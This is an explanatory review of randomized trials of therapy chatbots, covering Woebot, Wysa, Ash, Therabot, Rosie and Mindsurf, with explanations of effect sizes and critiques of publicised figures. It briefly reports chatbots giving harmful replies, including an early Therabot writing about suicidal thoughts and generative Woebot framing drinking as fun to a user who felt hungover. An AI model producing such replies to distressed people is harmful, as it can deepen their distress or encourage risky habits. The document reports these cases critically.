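# What randomized trials show about therapy chatbots and clinician-supervised care

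## What is a therapy chatbot, and how is one tested?

A therapy chatbot is a program that offers psychological support in conversation, usually through typed messages on a phone. Most address depression and anxiety. The idea dates from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, which picked key words out of what a person typed and built open-ended questions around them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* recounts that some people used ELIZA for emotional support, although Weizenbaum opposed treating mental disorders this way. Later chatbots range from scripted apps to systems built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

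Most therapy chatbots draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment for changing the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. Im and Woo name two of its central techniques in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025). In cognitive restructuring, a person writes down a painful thought, checks it against the facts and looks for a fairer one. In behavioural activation, the person schedules worthwhile or pleasant activities, because withdrawing from them tends to deepen low mood. Both are exercises with definite steps, which probably explains why developers found CBT easier to turn into software than more open-ended therapies.

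### From a typed message to a reply

Suppose a student types "I failed my exam and feel worthless".

A rule-based chatbot chooses each reply from a set that people wrote in advance. The best-documented example is Woebot, an American app that is no longer available. Its sessions mostly lasted five to ten minutes, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, describe it as a decision tree in which the user taps a suggested answer or types freely, and language-processing software interprets the typed text at certain points to choose the next branch. Its maker, Woebot Health, says that staff writers wrote every line and clinicians reviewed their work.

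In such a tree, one classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) would check the student's message for signs of danger. Another would match the message to a problem the writers foresaw, such as low mood or trouble with studies. The app would then return the stored line for that problem, similar to Woebot's line for loneliness ("I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely"), and ask whether that is the right problem. If the student confirmed, the tree would lead to an exercise. In one version of Woebot, this was the "Thought Challenger", in which the student would enter the thought "I am worthless", name the distortion in it (judging a whole person by one result) and write something more accurate.

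The reply depends on how the software sorts the user's message. Had the student typed "well, there goes my degree lol", the software might have picked the wrong branch. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* lists misread intentions, repetition and generic phrases of comfort among the drawbacks of this design. The advantage is that the developer knows every sentence a user could receive. Some scripted apps also use substantial machine learning, and Im and Woo put one of them, Wysa, in a middle category for that reason. But Scientific American reported that clinicians had approved all of Wysa's replies beforehand, so it counts as rule-based when chatbots are classified by who wrote their replies.

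A generative chatbot writes its reply with a language model instead of retrieving a stored line about failed exams. The model uses the conversation so far and the developer's instructions to predict a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. It adds that token to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The chatbot might ask the student what the exam meant to them, or say that the grade doesn't determine their worth as a person. If the student sent the same message again, the chatbot could word its reply differently.

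Developers usually put checks around this process. In 2023, Campellone, Flom and colleagues, a team at Woebot's maker, compared the scripted app with a partly generative version. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes the path of a message. A classifier screened each message for clear intent to harm oneself or others. Flagged messages never reached the language model, and the user could open a list of helplines instead. The student's "worthless" expresses distress without intent, so it would probably pass. Another classifier caught off-topic input, including attempts to override the developer's instructions. The remaining messages went to the model with a short set of rules, including not to diagnose or give medical advice. Software then checked the reply for format and forbidden words before the user saw it.

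Users in that trial judged that the generative version of the app had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Yet one user who shared only that they felt "hungover" received a reply that broke none of the rules but suggested that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The trial's language model is now several generations old, and newer ones write far better. But as *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* argues, a program can sound therapeutic without delivering a therapy as intended.

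### What the makers built it for, and who else is involved

Some generative chatbots are built specifically for mental health. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot on simulated CBT sessions written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Depending on the user's message, Therabot responds with empathy, validation, a specific technique or a request to say more (Psychiatric News, 2025). The company Slingshot AI built its chatbot, Ash, by further training a general language model on more than 900,000 hours of anonymized transcripts relevant to mental health, then adjusting its behaviour using clinicians' annotations.

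General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built for a wide range of tasks. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* points out that people report using them for emotional support, although they were not designed or validated as therapy. In the surveys collected in the scoping review, between 24% and 48.7% of language-model users turned to the models for mental health.

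A separate question is whether a clinician takes part. In standalone use, the person has only the chatbot. In a supervised hybrid, a chatbot or language model does part of the work and a clinician reviews, guides or treats. Limbic Care, for example, gave patients of England's National Health Service exercises and support between their group CBT sessions. (Im and Woo use "hybrid" for software that mixes scripts with machine learning, which has nothing to do with clinicians.)

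### Why improvement alone proves little

Researchers mostly measure the results with two questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. A total of 5 indicates mild depression, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, and above 20 severe. The GAD-7 scores seven anxiety symptoms the same way, for a total between 0 and 21, with scores above 10 indicating moderate anxiety and above 15 severe.

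Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, used both in a pilot study of Ash. They recruited 299 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, all with a score of at least 10 on one questionnaire or the other. The average PHQ-9 score stood at 15.45 when people joined and at 10.21 ten weeks later. That is a large fall, and GAD-7 scores fell too. But everyone in the study used Ash, so there is no way to see what would have happened to the same people without it, and Hull and colleagues accept that spontaneous remission or placebo effects may explain some of the improvement. (Three of the five are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, a fourth holds advisor shares and the fifth has received a research grant from the company.)

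People with depression can be expected to improve on average even without treatment, because symptoms come and go and people look for help when they feel worse than usual. In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) examined 8,744 patients of a Stockholm clinic that provides internet CBT, in which patients complete online modules and homework and psychologists give feedback by message. On average, these patients improved between signing up and first logging in, before they had seen any of the treatment.

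A longer wait predicted only slightly more improvement, so natural recovery probably doesn't explain all of it. Huhn and colleagues discuss several mechanisms that act faster. People may report their symptoms as more severe when they are asking for help, and contact with a clinician may itself bring relief. Any entry threshold also produces regression to the mean. If the threshold is 10, someone whose true score is 9 can get into the study by scoring 11 on a noisy measurement, while someone whose true score is 11 can be kept out by scoring 9. The group that enters therefore looks sicker than it is, and its average score drops at the next measurement even if nobody has changed.

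Ash's pilot was exposed to this because the questionnaires used to decide who could enter also supplied the starting scores. Other treatment makes the results harder to interpret, since 24% of participants were in psychotherapy at the time and 37% were taking psychiatric medication. The ten-week figures come from only 159 of the 299 participants, and those 299 included only people who had completed at least one follow-up.

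### Letting chance decide

To separate a chatbot's effect from other causes of improvement, a trial randomly assigns people to the chatbot or a control group. In the first Woebot trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues had a computer draw a number between 0 and 1 for each of 70 students. Students with numbers below 0.5 got Woebot, and the others got a link to a free government e-book about depression in college students. Groups formed this way can still differ at the start, but only by chance, which statistical tests can account for. Natural recovery, regression to the mean and outside treatment then affect both groups alike, so a difference at the end beyond what chance would produce is evidence that the chatbot caused it.

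A difference between the groups points to what the chatbot added to whatever the other group got. A waitlist control group gets nothing from the researchers during the trial and is offered the treatment afterwards. In the pilot trial reported in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, both groups kept their usual care from their own doctors, and the control group could use the app after 12 weeks. An active comparator group gets another treatment, program or material. The students' e-book is a modest example. Most trials test whether the chatbot group ends up better than the comparison group, but a few aim to show only that one treatment is not worse than another by more than a fixed margin (non-inferiority).

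People on a waitlist know they are on it, and both questionnaires rely on self-report, so hope and disappointment can affect the scores. A trial that compares two similar apps can hide from participants which one they were given. In the comparison of scripted and generative Woebot, 66% of the generative group identified their version correctly, but only 34% of the scripted group did. This is roughly what would happen if two thirds of each group had guessed "generative".

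Attrition is the loss of participants from a trial's outcome measurements. A participant who deletes the chatbot in the first week but answers the final questionnaire has not been lost. The first Woebot trial lost 9% of the chatbot group and 31% of the e-book group. Uneven attrition is a problem because those who leave may differ from those who stay, so comparing those who remain is no longer a comparison of the randomly assigned groups.

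Intention-to-treat analysis is meant to keep the groups comparable by analyzing everyone in the group to which they were randomized, whether or not they used the treatment. Researchers still have to account for missing scores. Fitzpatrick and colleagues used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing score several times with values predicted from the recorded data. This method assumes that the recorded data account for who went missing. If people left because they were getting worse, and their earlier answers didn't indicate this, the imputed scores will make their outcomes look better than they were.

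Researchers should also record adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant during the trial, such as a hospital admission or a broken ankle, whether or not the treatment caused it. The definition is broad so that comparing the groups can help show what the treatment caused, but this only works if researchers look equally hard for adverse events in both. That is difficult with a waitlist, because people on it have no app conversations to check. Campellone and colleagues could check conversations in both groups because both had an app.

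### How large is an effect?

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the standardized mean difference, written *d*:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{chatbot}}}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad SD_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)SD_1^2 + (n_2-1)SD_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

Here *M* is a group's average score at the end, *n* is its size and *SD* is its standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Higher scores are worse, so a positive *d* here means the chatbot group did better on average, though some papers reverse the sign. Hedges' *g*, a variant of *d*, corrects for small samples and is otherwise almost the same.

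In an invented example, 100 people join a trial, 50 in each group, and both groups start with an average PHQ-9 score of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. Eight weeks later the control group averages 13 and the chatbot group 10, with a standard deviation of 6 in each, so *d* = (13 − 10) / 6 = 0.5. Without a control group, the only available comparison is the chatbot users' change from 15 to 10. Dividing those 5 points by the starting standard deviation of 5 gives a before-and-after *d* of 1.0, which makes the effect look twice as large even though the chatbot users' scores are the same.

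By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Multiplying an effect size by the standard deviation converts it to questionnaire points. The Ash pilot provides realistic standard deviations: 4.95 at the start and 6.11 at ten weeks for the PHQ-9, and 4.39 and 5.40 for the GAD-7.

| *d* | PHQ-9 points | GAD-7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
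| 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.1 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 to 4.9 | 3.5 to 4.3 |

One PHQ-9 point is one symptom, such as poor sleep, moving one step on its four-step scale. An effect of 0.2 is about one point for the average participant, and many people wouldn't notice it. A drop of four or five points can take someone from moderately severe depression to moderate. A weakness of *d* is that the same benefit produces a bigger effect in a trial whose participants have similar scores. A 3-point difference is a *d* of 0.6 with the smaller PHQ-9 standard deviation and 0.5 with the larger.

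The comparison group matters even more. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) pooled 333 trials of therapies that involved human support. The average effect was 0.95 against waitlists and 0.63 against usual care, and the gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between the trials. The therapy groups did about equally well in both sets of trials, but the waitlist groups improved by only 0.37, compared with 0.64 for the usual-care groups. One suggested explanation is that people who expect treatment later put off changing until it starts.

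Figures like these also give a rough benchmark for Ash, whose before-and-after *d* for depression was 0.93. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants in Digital-Based Psychological Intervention* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) measured how much control groups improved in 107 trials of digital therapy. Between 9 and 24 weeks after the start, the improvement was 0.29 on waitlists and 0.65 under usual care. This suggests that between 1.5 and 3.5 points of the 5.2-point drop in PHQ-9 scores might have happened without Ash. The upper end seems more likely, since Ash's users were free to get other care and many did. Hull and colleagues prefer a lower benchmark, a placebo effect of 0.28 for digital interventions, which would mean that most of the improvement was due to Ash.

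## Do rule-based chatbots reduce depression and anxiety?

Rule-based chatbots probably reduce depression a little over a few weeks. The most encouraging results come from small early trials in which students got either a chatbot or something to read, but these trials had conflicting results for anxiety. Two newer trials, of Wysa among NHS patients and of Woebot among new mothers, found no clear benefit for depression or anxiety, but both were much smaller than planned.

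### The first trials, in students

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited the 70 students for the first Woebot trial through a university community's social media site. The students were aged 18 to 28 and said they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. The 34 in the Woebot group could use the app for up to 20 sessions over two weeks. Im and Woo report that this group had lower depression than the e-book group at the end, with a *d* of 0.44, but that anxiety did not differ significantly. If the students' scores were about as spread out as those in the Ash pilot, a *d* of 0.44 is a difference of between two and three points on the PHQ-9.

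That estimate is imprecise. With groups of 34 and 36 people, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about zero to 0.9, although adjusting for starting scores would narrow it somewhat. The true effect could have been negligible or large. The result is also less certain because attrition was uneven and the students knew whether they had been given a chatbot or a book. At least one author was affiliated with the app's maker, then called Woebot Labs. Two weeks is too short to learn whether any benefit lasts.

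In 2018, Fulmer and colleagues published a similar trial of Tess, a chatbot that works by text message. They divided 75 university students into three groups and followed them for two to four weeks, again using an e-book as the comparison. Im and Woo report that both depression and anxiety fell more with Tess than with the e-book, and that hardly anyone dropped out, but they give no effect size. Tess appeared to help with anxiety while Woebot did not, but in groups this small, chance alone could easily produce that difference even if the two apps work equally well.

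An early trial tested Wysa on 68 Canadian adults with arthritis or diabetes. After four weeks, depression and anxiety had both fallen relative to a control group, though the review again gives no effect size. Im and Woo conclude that chatbots based on CBT consistently reduce depression in the short term and have mixed effects on anxiety. Their conclusion fits these trials, but most participants were volunteers who had not come to a clinic for treatment of depression or anxiety.

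### Wysa on an NHS waiting list

NHS Talking Therapies is England's public programme of psychological treatment for common mental health problems, and people often have to wait for it. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Wysa helped people on the waiting lists of three services in London. At least one author is affiliated with Wysa. The researchers excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts or scored above 15 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. Of 2,161 people screened, 76 entered the trial and were assigned to Wysa or a control group in a 2:1 ratio. Twelve weeks later, the researchers had final scores for 46 of them, 30 in the Wysa group and 16 in the control group.

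Average PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.62 points in the Wysa group, from 11.9 to 9.28, and by 2.59 points in the control group, from 11.0 to 8.41. Anxiety scores fell by 2.32 points in the Wysa group and 3.71 points in the control group.

Many people in this trial didn't wait long for therapy, although Meinert and colleagues call the comparison a waitlist control. Both groups received standard care, and the people analyzed had an average of almost six NHS therapy sessions during the trial. In effect, the trial tested whether Wysa adds anything to the wait plus the first weeks of therapy. That is harder to show than a benefit over no treatment, because therapy may already produce much of the improvement that an app could.

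Twelve of the 30 people in the Wysa group never used the app, so any benefit to the other 18 would look smaller in the group's average. All four participants the researchers interviewed found the chatbot's conversation limited, predictable and repetitive, and it remembered earlier conversations inconsistently. One called it "very judgement free", but another comment was that a vulnerable person could take its tone as sarcastic or critical.

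### Why 46 people cannot settle the question

The near-identical drops in depression are weak evidence that Wysa has no effect, because individual scores varied so much. At twelve weeks, the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores was 6.56 in the Wysa group and 3.82 in the control group. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, called the standard error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{6.56^2}{30} + \frac{3.82^2}{16}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

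With groups of this size, chance differences in who was assigned to each group would typically make the measured effect miss the true effect by about 1.5 points, which is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or about three points here.

Meinert and colleagues' own analysis, which adjusted for starting scores, gives an interval of almost the same width. Their best estimate is that the Wysa group ended 0.28 points worse, with an interval from 2.82 points better to 3.37 points worse.

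Before the trial, the researchers had decided that a 2-point difference would matter clinically, and a benefit of that size lies well inside that interval. If Wysa did lower scores by 2 points, a trial this size would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had calculated that they needed 393 people for an 80% chance of detecting such a benefit, and planned to recruit 480 to allow for dropouts. But approvals came late and the funding had a fixed end date, so they recruited for four and a half months instead of seven. Referrals were also lower than expected, and many patients started treatment too quickly to be eligible.

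The result is consistent with the first Woebot trial. Woebot's effect size of 0.44 would be about 2.5 points given the spread of scores in the Wysa trial, and the confidence interval includes a benefit of that size. It also includes the possibility that Wysa made people slightly worse. Four times as many participants would have cut the margin of error from about three points to one and a half.

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for bias from missing data or differences between the groups. The researchers had no final scores for 30 of the 76 people, and their statistician advised against filling in the missing values because the sample was so small. Among the remaining 46, people with Wysa had been on the waiting list for an average of 87 days, compared with 43 days in the control group. Adjusting for waiting time and several other characteristics barely changed the estimate,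 but 46 people are too few for such adjustments to correct for much.

### Woebot after childbirth

Woebot's developers also adapted the app for women who had recently given birth. In an early trial, 192 American women either used Woebot for six weeks or had usual care. Im and Woo report that the Woebot group improved more on the PHQ-9. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, or on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire designed to detect depression around childbirth. If Woebot had substantially reduced depression, both depression questionnaires would probably have shown it.

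Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026), in *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, report a larger trial. They recruited women less than three months after birth through PowerMom, an American research app for maternal health, and compared eight weeks of Woebot with a waitlist. The main aim was to find out whether women would use the program and like it, and those who answered the final questionnaires rated it highly. Half of the Woebot group used it on nine days or fewer. (Woebot Health is among the authors' affiliations.)

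The analysis of depression covered the 97 women who had at least mild symptoms at the start. Average scores on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts) fell by 0.7 points in the Woebot group and did not change in the waitlist group. The difference favoured Woebot but was small (*d* = 0.16) and not statistically significant. Nine of the 48 women in the Woebot group and nine of the 49 on the waitlist improved by at least four points.

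Some of the other analyses look better for Woebot, but they are less reliable. At eight weeks, the Woebot group's average score was 1.5 points lower than the waitlist group's, but about half of that gap existed at the start. Another analysis included only participants who had followed the trial's protocol and found a moderate effect of 0.57, which was still not significant. To be included, women in the Woebot group had to open the app at least once a week for at least half of the eight weeks. This rule could remove people only from the Woebot group, so it excluded women who gave up on the app but kept similar women in the waitlist group. Women who are already recovering may also find it easier to keep using an app.

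Anxiety hardly differed between the groups, but perceived stress improved by 1.59 points more with Woebot on a scale from 0 to 40. Taken alone, that result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, stress was one of several exploratory measures, and the women knew whether they had the app. The difference had mostly disappeared by week 16, after the waitlist group also got Woebot. This is consistent with a real benefit, but also with relief at finally getting the promised treatment.

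This trial was also too small to answer the question about depression. Ajayi and colleagues had planned for 450 women, but the sponsor ended enrolment after 296 had consented, because the trial had reached its diversity target and the sponsor wanted results sooner. The final sample of 267 left out 14 women who withdrew, 12 of them from the Woebot group, which weakens the claim that the analysis was intention-to-treat. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and previous depression, the trial estimated a benefit of about 1 point, with an interval from 2.69 points better to 0.69 points worse. A benefit of 2 points is therefore also possible here.

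The program these women used is no longer available to download. Woebot's consumer app has also been withdrawn, as *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* notes. Ajayi and colleagues add that the US Food and Drug Administration had not evaluated, cleared or approved either the postpartum program or Woebot. The Woebot trials are still useful as evidence about scripted CBT chatbots in general, but they can't help someone choose an app today.

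### The trial behind the November 2026 headlines

Another trial with new mothers made the news in November 2026, under headlines such as Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026). It tested Rosie, a generative chatbot, so we can infer little from the result about scripted apps. Rosie is also designed to answer questions about pregnancy and babies rather than to provide therapy. The hope is that good information will make mothers less anxious. *Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers* describes the app's other features, including videos, daily health tips and a discussion forum.

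The trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*, enrolled 400 English-speaking people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* that half got Rosie and half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month. People with Rosie earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45, and nearly all asked at least one. The researchers compared the groups' depression and anxiety after 12 months, a far longer follow-up than in any Woebot or Wysa trial.

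*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, October 2026), a much smaller study of the Spanish version, followed 30 women for three months, again with a book club as the comparison. When a mother asks a question, the software searches a collection of passages from health authorities and medical centres and passes the ten most relevant to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which writes an answer based on them. If a message contains words that suggest a crisis, such as suicide or heavy bleeding, the software bypasses the model and shows a fixed safety message. The English version in the 400-person trial may have used a different model.

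In the Spanish pilot, anxiety fell by a statistically significant 2 points in the Rosie group. But it also fell by 1.46 points in the book club, and chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. Depression and stress did not differ significantly either.

The larger trial's results are much more precise. The table shows them alongside those of the two newer trials of rule-based chatbots. Each figure is the difference in questionnaire points between the chatbot and control groups, so a negative number favours the chatbot.

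| Trial | People | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa, NHS waiting list (Meinert and colleagues) | 46 analyzed | 0.3 (−2.8 to 3.4) | 1.3 (−1.2 to 3.8) |
| Woebot after childbirth (Ajayi and colleagues) | 97 for depression, up to 267 for anxiety | −1.0 (−2.7 to 0.7) | −0.1 (−0.9 to 0.8) |
| Rosie (Gallagher) | 400 enrolled | −0.2 (−1.1 to 0.6) | 0.1 (−0.8 to 1.0) |

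For depression, only the Rosie trial has an interval narrow enough to rule out an average benefit of 2 points, but half of its participants started with a PHQ-9 score of 3 or lower and a GAD-7 score of 2 or lower. Most had almost no symptoms, so even an effective treatment could hardly have lowered the average by 2 points. The anxiety result in the Woebot trial has the same problem, since the typical starting score was 4.

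Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group also reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months than the group given children's books. Gallagher notes that the difference did not appear when the researchers analyzed all the time points together, and that their possible explanations include chance and greater awareness of symptoms. The researchers also suggest that chatbots of this kind may work better as an addition to care than alone, but their trial did not test this.

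## Do generative chatbots help more than being on a waiting list?

Generative chatbots probably help people with symptoms of depression or anxiety more than being on a waiting list does, though by less than the publicity suggests. Four recent trials compared a generative chatbot, or an app built around one, with a waitlist. Depression scores fell about 3.5 points further with Therabot than on the waitlist, and about 1.6 points further with Mindsurf, an app tested in Mexico. A Swedish trial of chatbots for social anxiety was too small to be conclusive. An app for American college students improved their mood a little but had no detectable effect on depression or anxiety.

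### How Dartmouth built and tested Therabot

Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, began the project in 2019, according to Valley News (2026). Their first two attempts went badly. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the first chatbot wrote about feeling despair and having suicidal thoughts, and the second kept tracing users' problems to their parents.

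The team built the version used in the trial by fine-tuning a language model on simulated therapy sessions that its experts had written. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples so that its replies resemble them. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that Therabot took more than 100,000 hours of work. Heinz told Valley News that the team trained its own model from scratch, but the trial paper describes fine-tuning, so he may have been referring to the training conversations. Staff checked Therabot's replies after users had received them and contacted the user if one was inappropriate, so the trial tested a chatbot supervised by people.

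Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth published the results in March 2025. They had recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. At the start, 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. The researchers placed each person in one of the three diagnostic groups and randomized within it, which kept the mix of conditions similar in both arms of the trial. Dartmouth's publicity describes the participants as diagnosed, but according to Psychiatric News they reported their own symptoms.

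For four weeks, the 106 people in the Therabot group got daily prompts to use the app. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. The other 104 people waited eight weeks for access. On average, users sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with Therabot. Only seven people left the trial, so missing data are a much smaller concern than in the Wysa and Woebot trials.

### Where the 51% figure comes from

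Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced that symptoms of depression had fallen by 51% on average, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. The university was still publicizing these figures in July 2026, in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*. All three are before-and-after changes among people who had Therabot. They don't subtract the improvement on the waitlist, which for depression was considerable:

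| Time since the start | Fall in PHQ-9 with Therabot | Fall on the waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The average starting score was presumably about 15.5, since a fall of 7.93 points is 51% of that. If the waitlist group started at the same level, its symptoms fell by about 27% without Therabot. The estimated effect of Therabot is therefore 24 percentage points, slightly less than half of the advertised 51%.

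This is still a substantial benefit. If the 142 people with depression were split about evenly, the margin of error at four weeks is roughly two points either way, so the true difference probably lies between 1.5 and 5.5 points. The standardized difference follows from the standard deviations of the changes, 6.12 points with Therabot and 6.03 on the waitlist:

$$d = \frac{6.13 - 2.63}{\sqrt{(6.12^2 + 6.03^2)/2}} = \frac{3.50}{6.08} \approx 0.58$$

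The same calculation at eight weeks gives 0.62. Both are moderate effects by the usual convention. The trial paper reports a larger *d* for depression, of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, because it calculated *d* in another way. Its statistical model produced an odds ratio (OR), which here compares the two groups' odds of having improved past any given level. A standard formula converts the logarithm of that ratio to *d*:

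$$d = \ln(\text{OR}) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}$$

A *d* of 0.8 to 0.9 corresponds to odds between four and five times as high with Therabot. The conversion is valid, but it expresses the effect relative to the variation that the model leaves unexplained. Models for repeated measurements usually account for stable differences between people first, which leaves less variation to divide by, so the same benefit in points gives a bigger *d*. This probably explains most of the gap between 0.6 and 0.9, and it makes the paper's figure hard to compare with those from trials that divided a difference in averages by a standard deviation.

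The choice matters because people have based claims on it. Jacobson compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", and MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) said that bots can be as effective as human clinicians or more so. No human therapist took part in the trial. When Cuijpers and colleagues pooled trials of therapies with human support, the average effect against waitlists was 0.95. Therabot's *d* looks close to that using the paper's figure, but about a third lower when calculated from the average changes. Even the second comparison is rough, since the participants and the length of treatment differed.

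The paper reports a *d* of 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight for anxiety, and 0.82 and 0.63 for weight concerns. These estimates are probably too high for the same reason, and they are also imprecise. The interval around the 0.63 estimate runs from 0.07 to 1.18. Therabot seems to have helped with all three problems, but the trial can't show whether it helped with one more than another.

Therabot is available only in research studies. In August 2026, Heinz could not tell Valley News when or whether it would reach the market. Two commercial products also called Therabot have no connection to Dartmouth.

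### Mindsurf and 1,964 women in Mexico

Participants in the Therabot trial got daily reminders for a month and answered questionnaires for two months. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) describes a much larger trial that followed people for six months. It tested Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines a generative chatbot trained in CBT techniques with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The three researchers work at the University of Texas at Austin and declare no financial ties to the company.

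The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram in April and May 2025. About 826,000 people saw the advertisements, 31,000 clicked on them and 6,690 completed the first survey. Eligible women lived in Mexico, were between 18 and 50, had no graduate education, had a household income below about $1,435 a month, and reported at least mild distress on a four-question screening test. The researchers also asked the women to sign a pledge to keep taking part, and randomized the 1,964 who signed. Half got free access to the full app immediately, and the other half got it after six months.

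The pledge seems to have worked, since 95% answered the survey at one month and 82% at six months. The table shows the average intention-to-treat difference between the groups.

| Outcome | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-8 points) | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7 points) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Overall mental health (standard deviations) | +0.31 | +0.32 | +0.25 |
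| Sleep (standard deviations) | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| Saw a psychologist or therapist in the past month (percentage points) | +3 | +5 | +8 |

Across the three surveys, the app improved an overall measure of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being by 0.29 standard deviations. The 95% interval for the improvement in depression is about 1.4 to 1.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the whole interval is just below the 2-point difference that the researchers in the Wysa trial had chosen as clinically important. The effect looks larger in the share of women with at least moderate depression, which at a typical survey was 50% with the app and 62% without it. Many women scored near the threshold of 10, so a small average shift moved many of them across it.

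Angelucci and colleagues write that Therabot reduced depression by 1.5 points, about as much as Mindsurf. But the difference calculated from the changes in the Therabot trial is 3.5 points, more than twice as large. This larger difference doesn't show that Therabot is the better program, because Mindsurf's Mexican sample included many women with only mild distress, who had less room to improve. Mindsurf reduced depression by 2.6 points among women with moderate distress at the start, 1.1 among those with mild distress and, less predictably, only 1.4 among those with severe distress.

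Women with the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week, or about one fewer day every three months. Their employment rate was 3 percentage points higher than the control group's 50%, but the researchers had not named employment as an outcome in advance and found no clear change in hours worked.

Women with the app were more likely to see a therapist, which is perhaps the most interesting result because critics worry that chatbots will draw people away from therapists. About 20% of them had seen a psychologist or therapist in the previous month, compared with about 15% of the control group, and the gap grew over time. The increase came almost entirely from women with moderate or severe distress. Only four women contacted a therapist through the app, so referrals can't be the reason. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that finding a therapist and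 keeping appointments gets easier when symptoms become more manageable.

Some of the improvement in mental health could have come from more therapy rather than from Mindsurf, but the researchers estimate that therapy accounts for at most 5% of the effect. That is plausible, since only one woman in twenty increased her use of therapy. The benefit also lasted after most women had stopped opening the app.

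The trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the rest of Mindsurf, because the control group didn't have the conversations, the exercises or the diary. Women may have improved because the chatbot talked them through a bad night, or because a recorded breathing exercise helped them sleep. The researchers couldn't check because they had no access to the conversations.

### Two chatbots for social anxiety

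In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of therapy matters. They randomized 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder to a CBT chatbot, a psychodynamic chatbot or a waitlist, 34 in each group. Psychodynamic therapy helps people notice feelings they avoid and patterns they repeat in relationships. Both chatbots ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model from Anthropic. One instance of the model planned the treatment over time, and another checked each reply against the treatment protocol and safety rules before the user saw it.

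After four weeks, social anxiety had not fallen significantly more with either the psychodynamic chatbot or the CBT chatbot than on the waitlist. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, scores fell by 9.6 points with the psychodynamic chatbot, 8.8 with the CBT chatbot and 6.6 on the waitlist. The before-and-after effect sizes were 0.79, 0.72 and 0.54, respectively.

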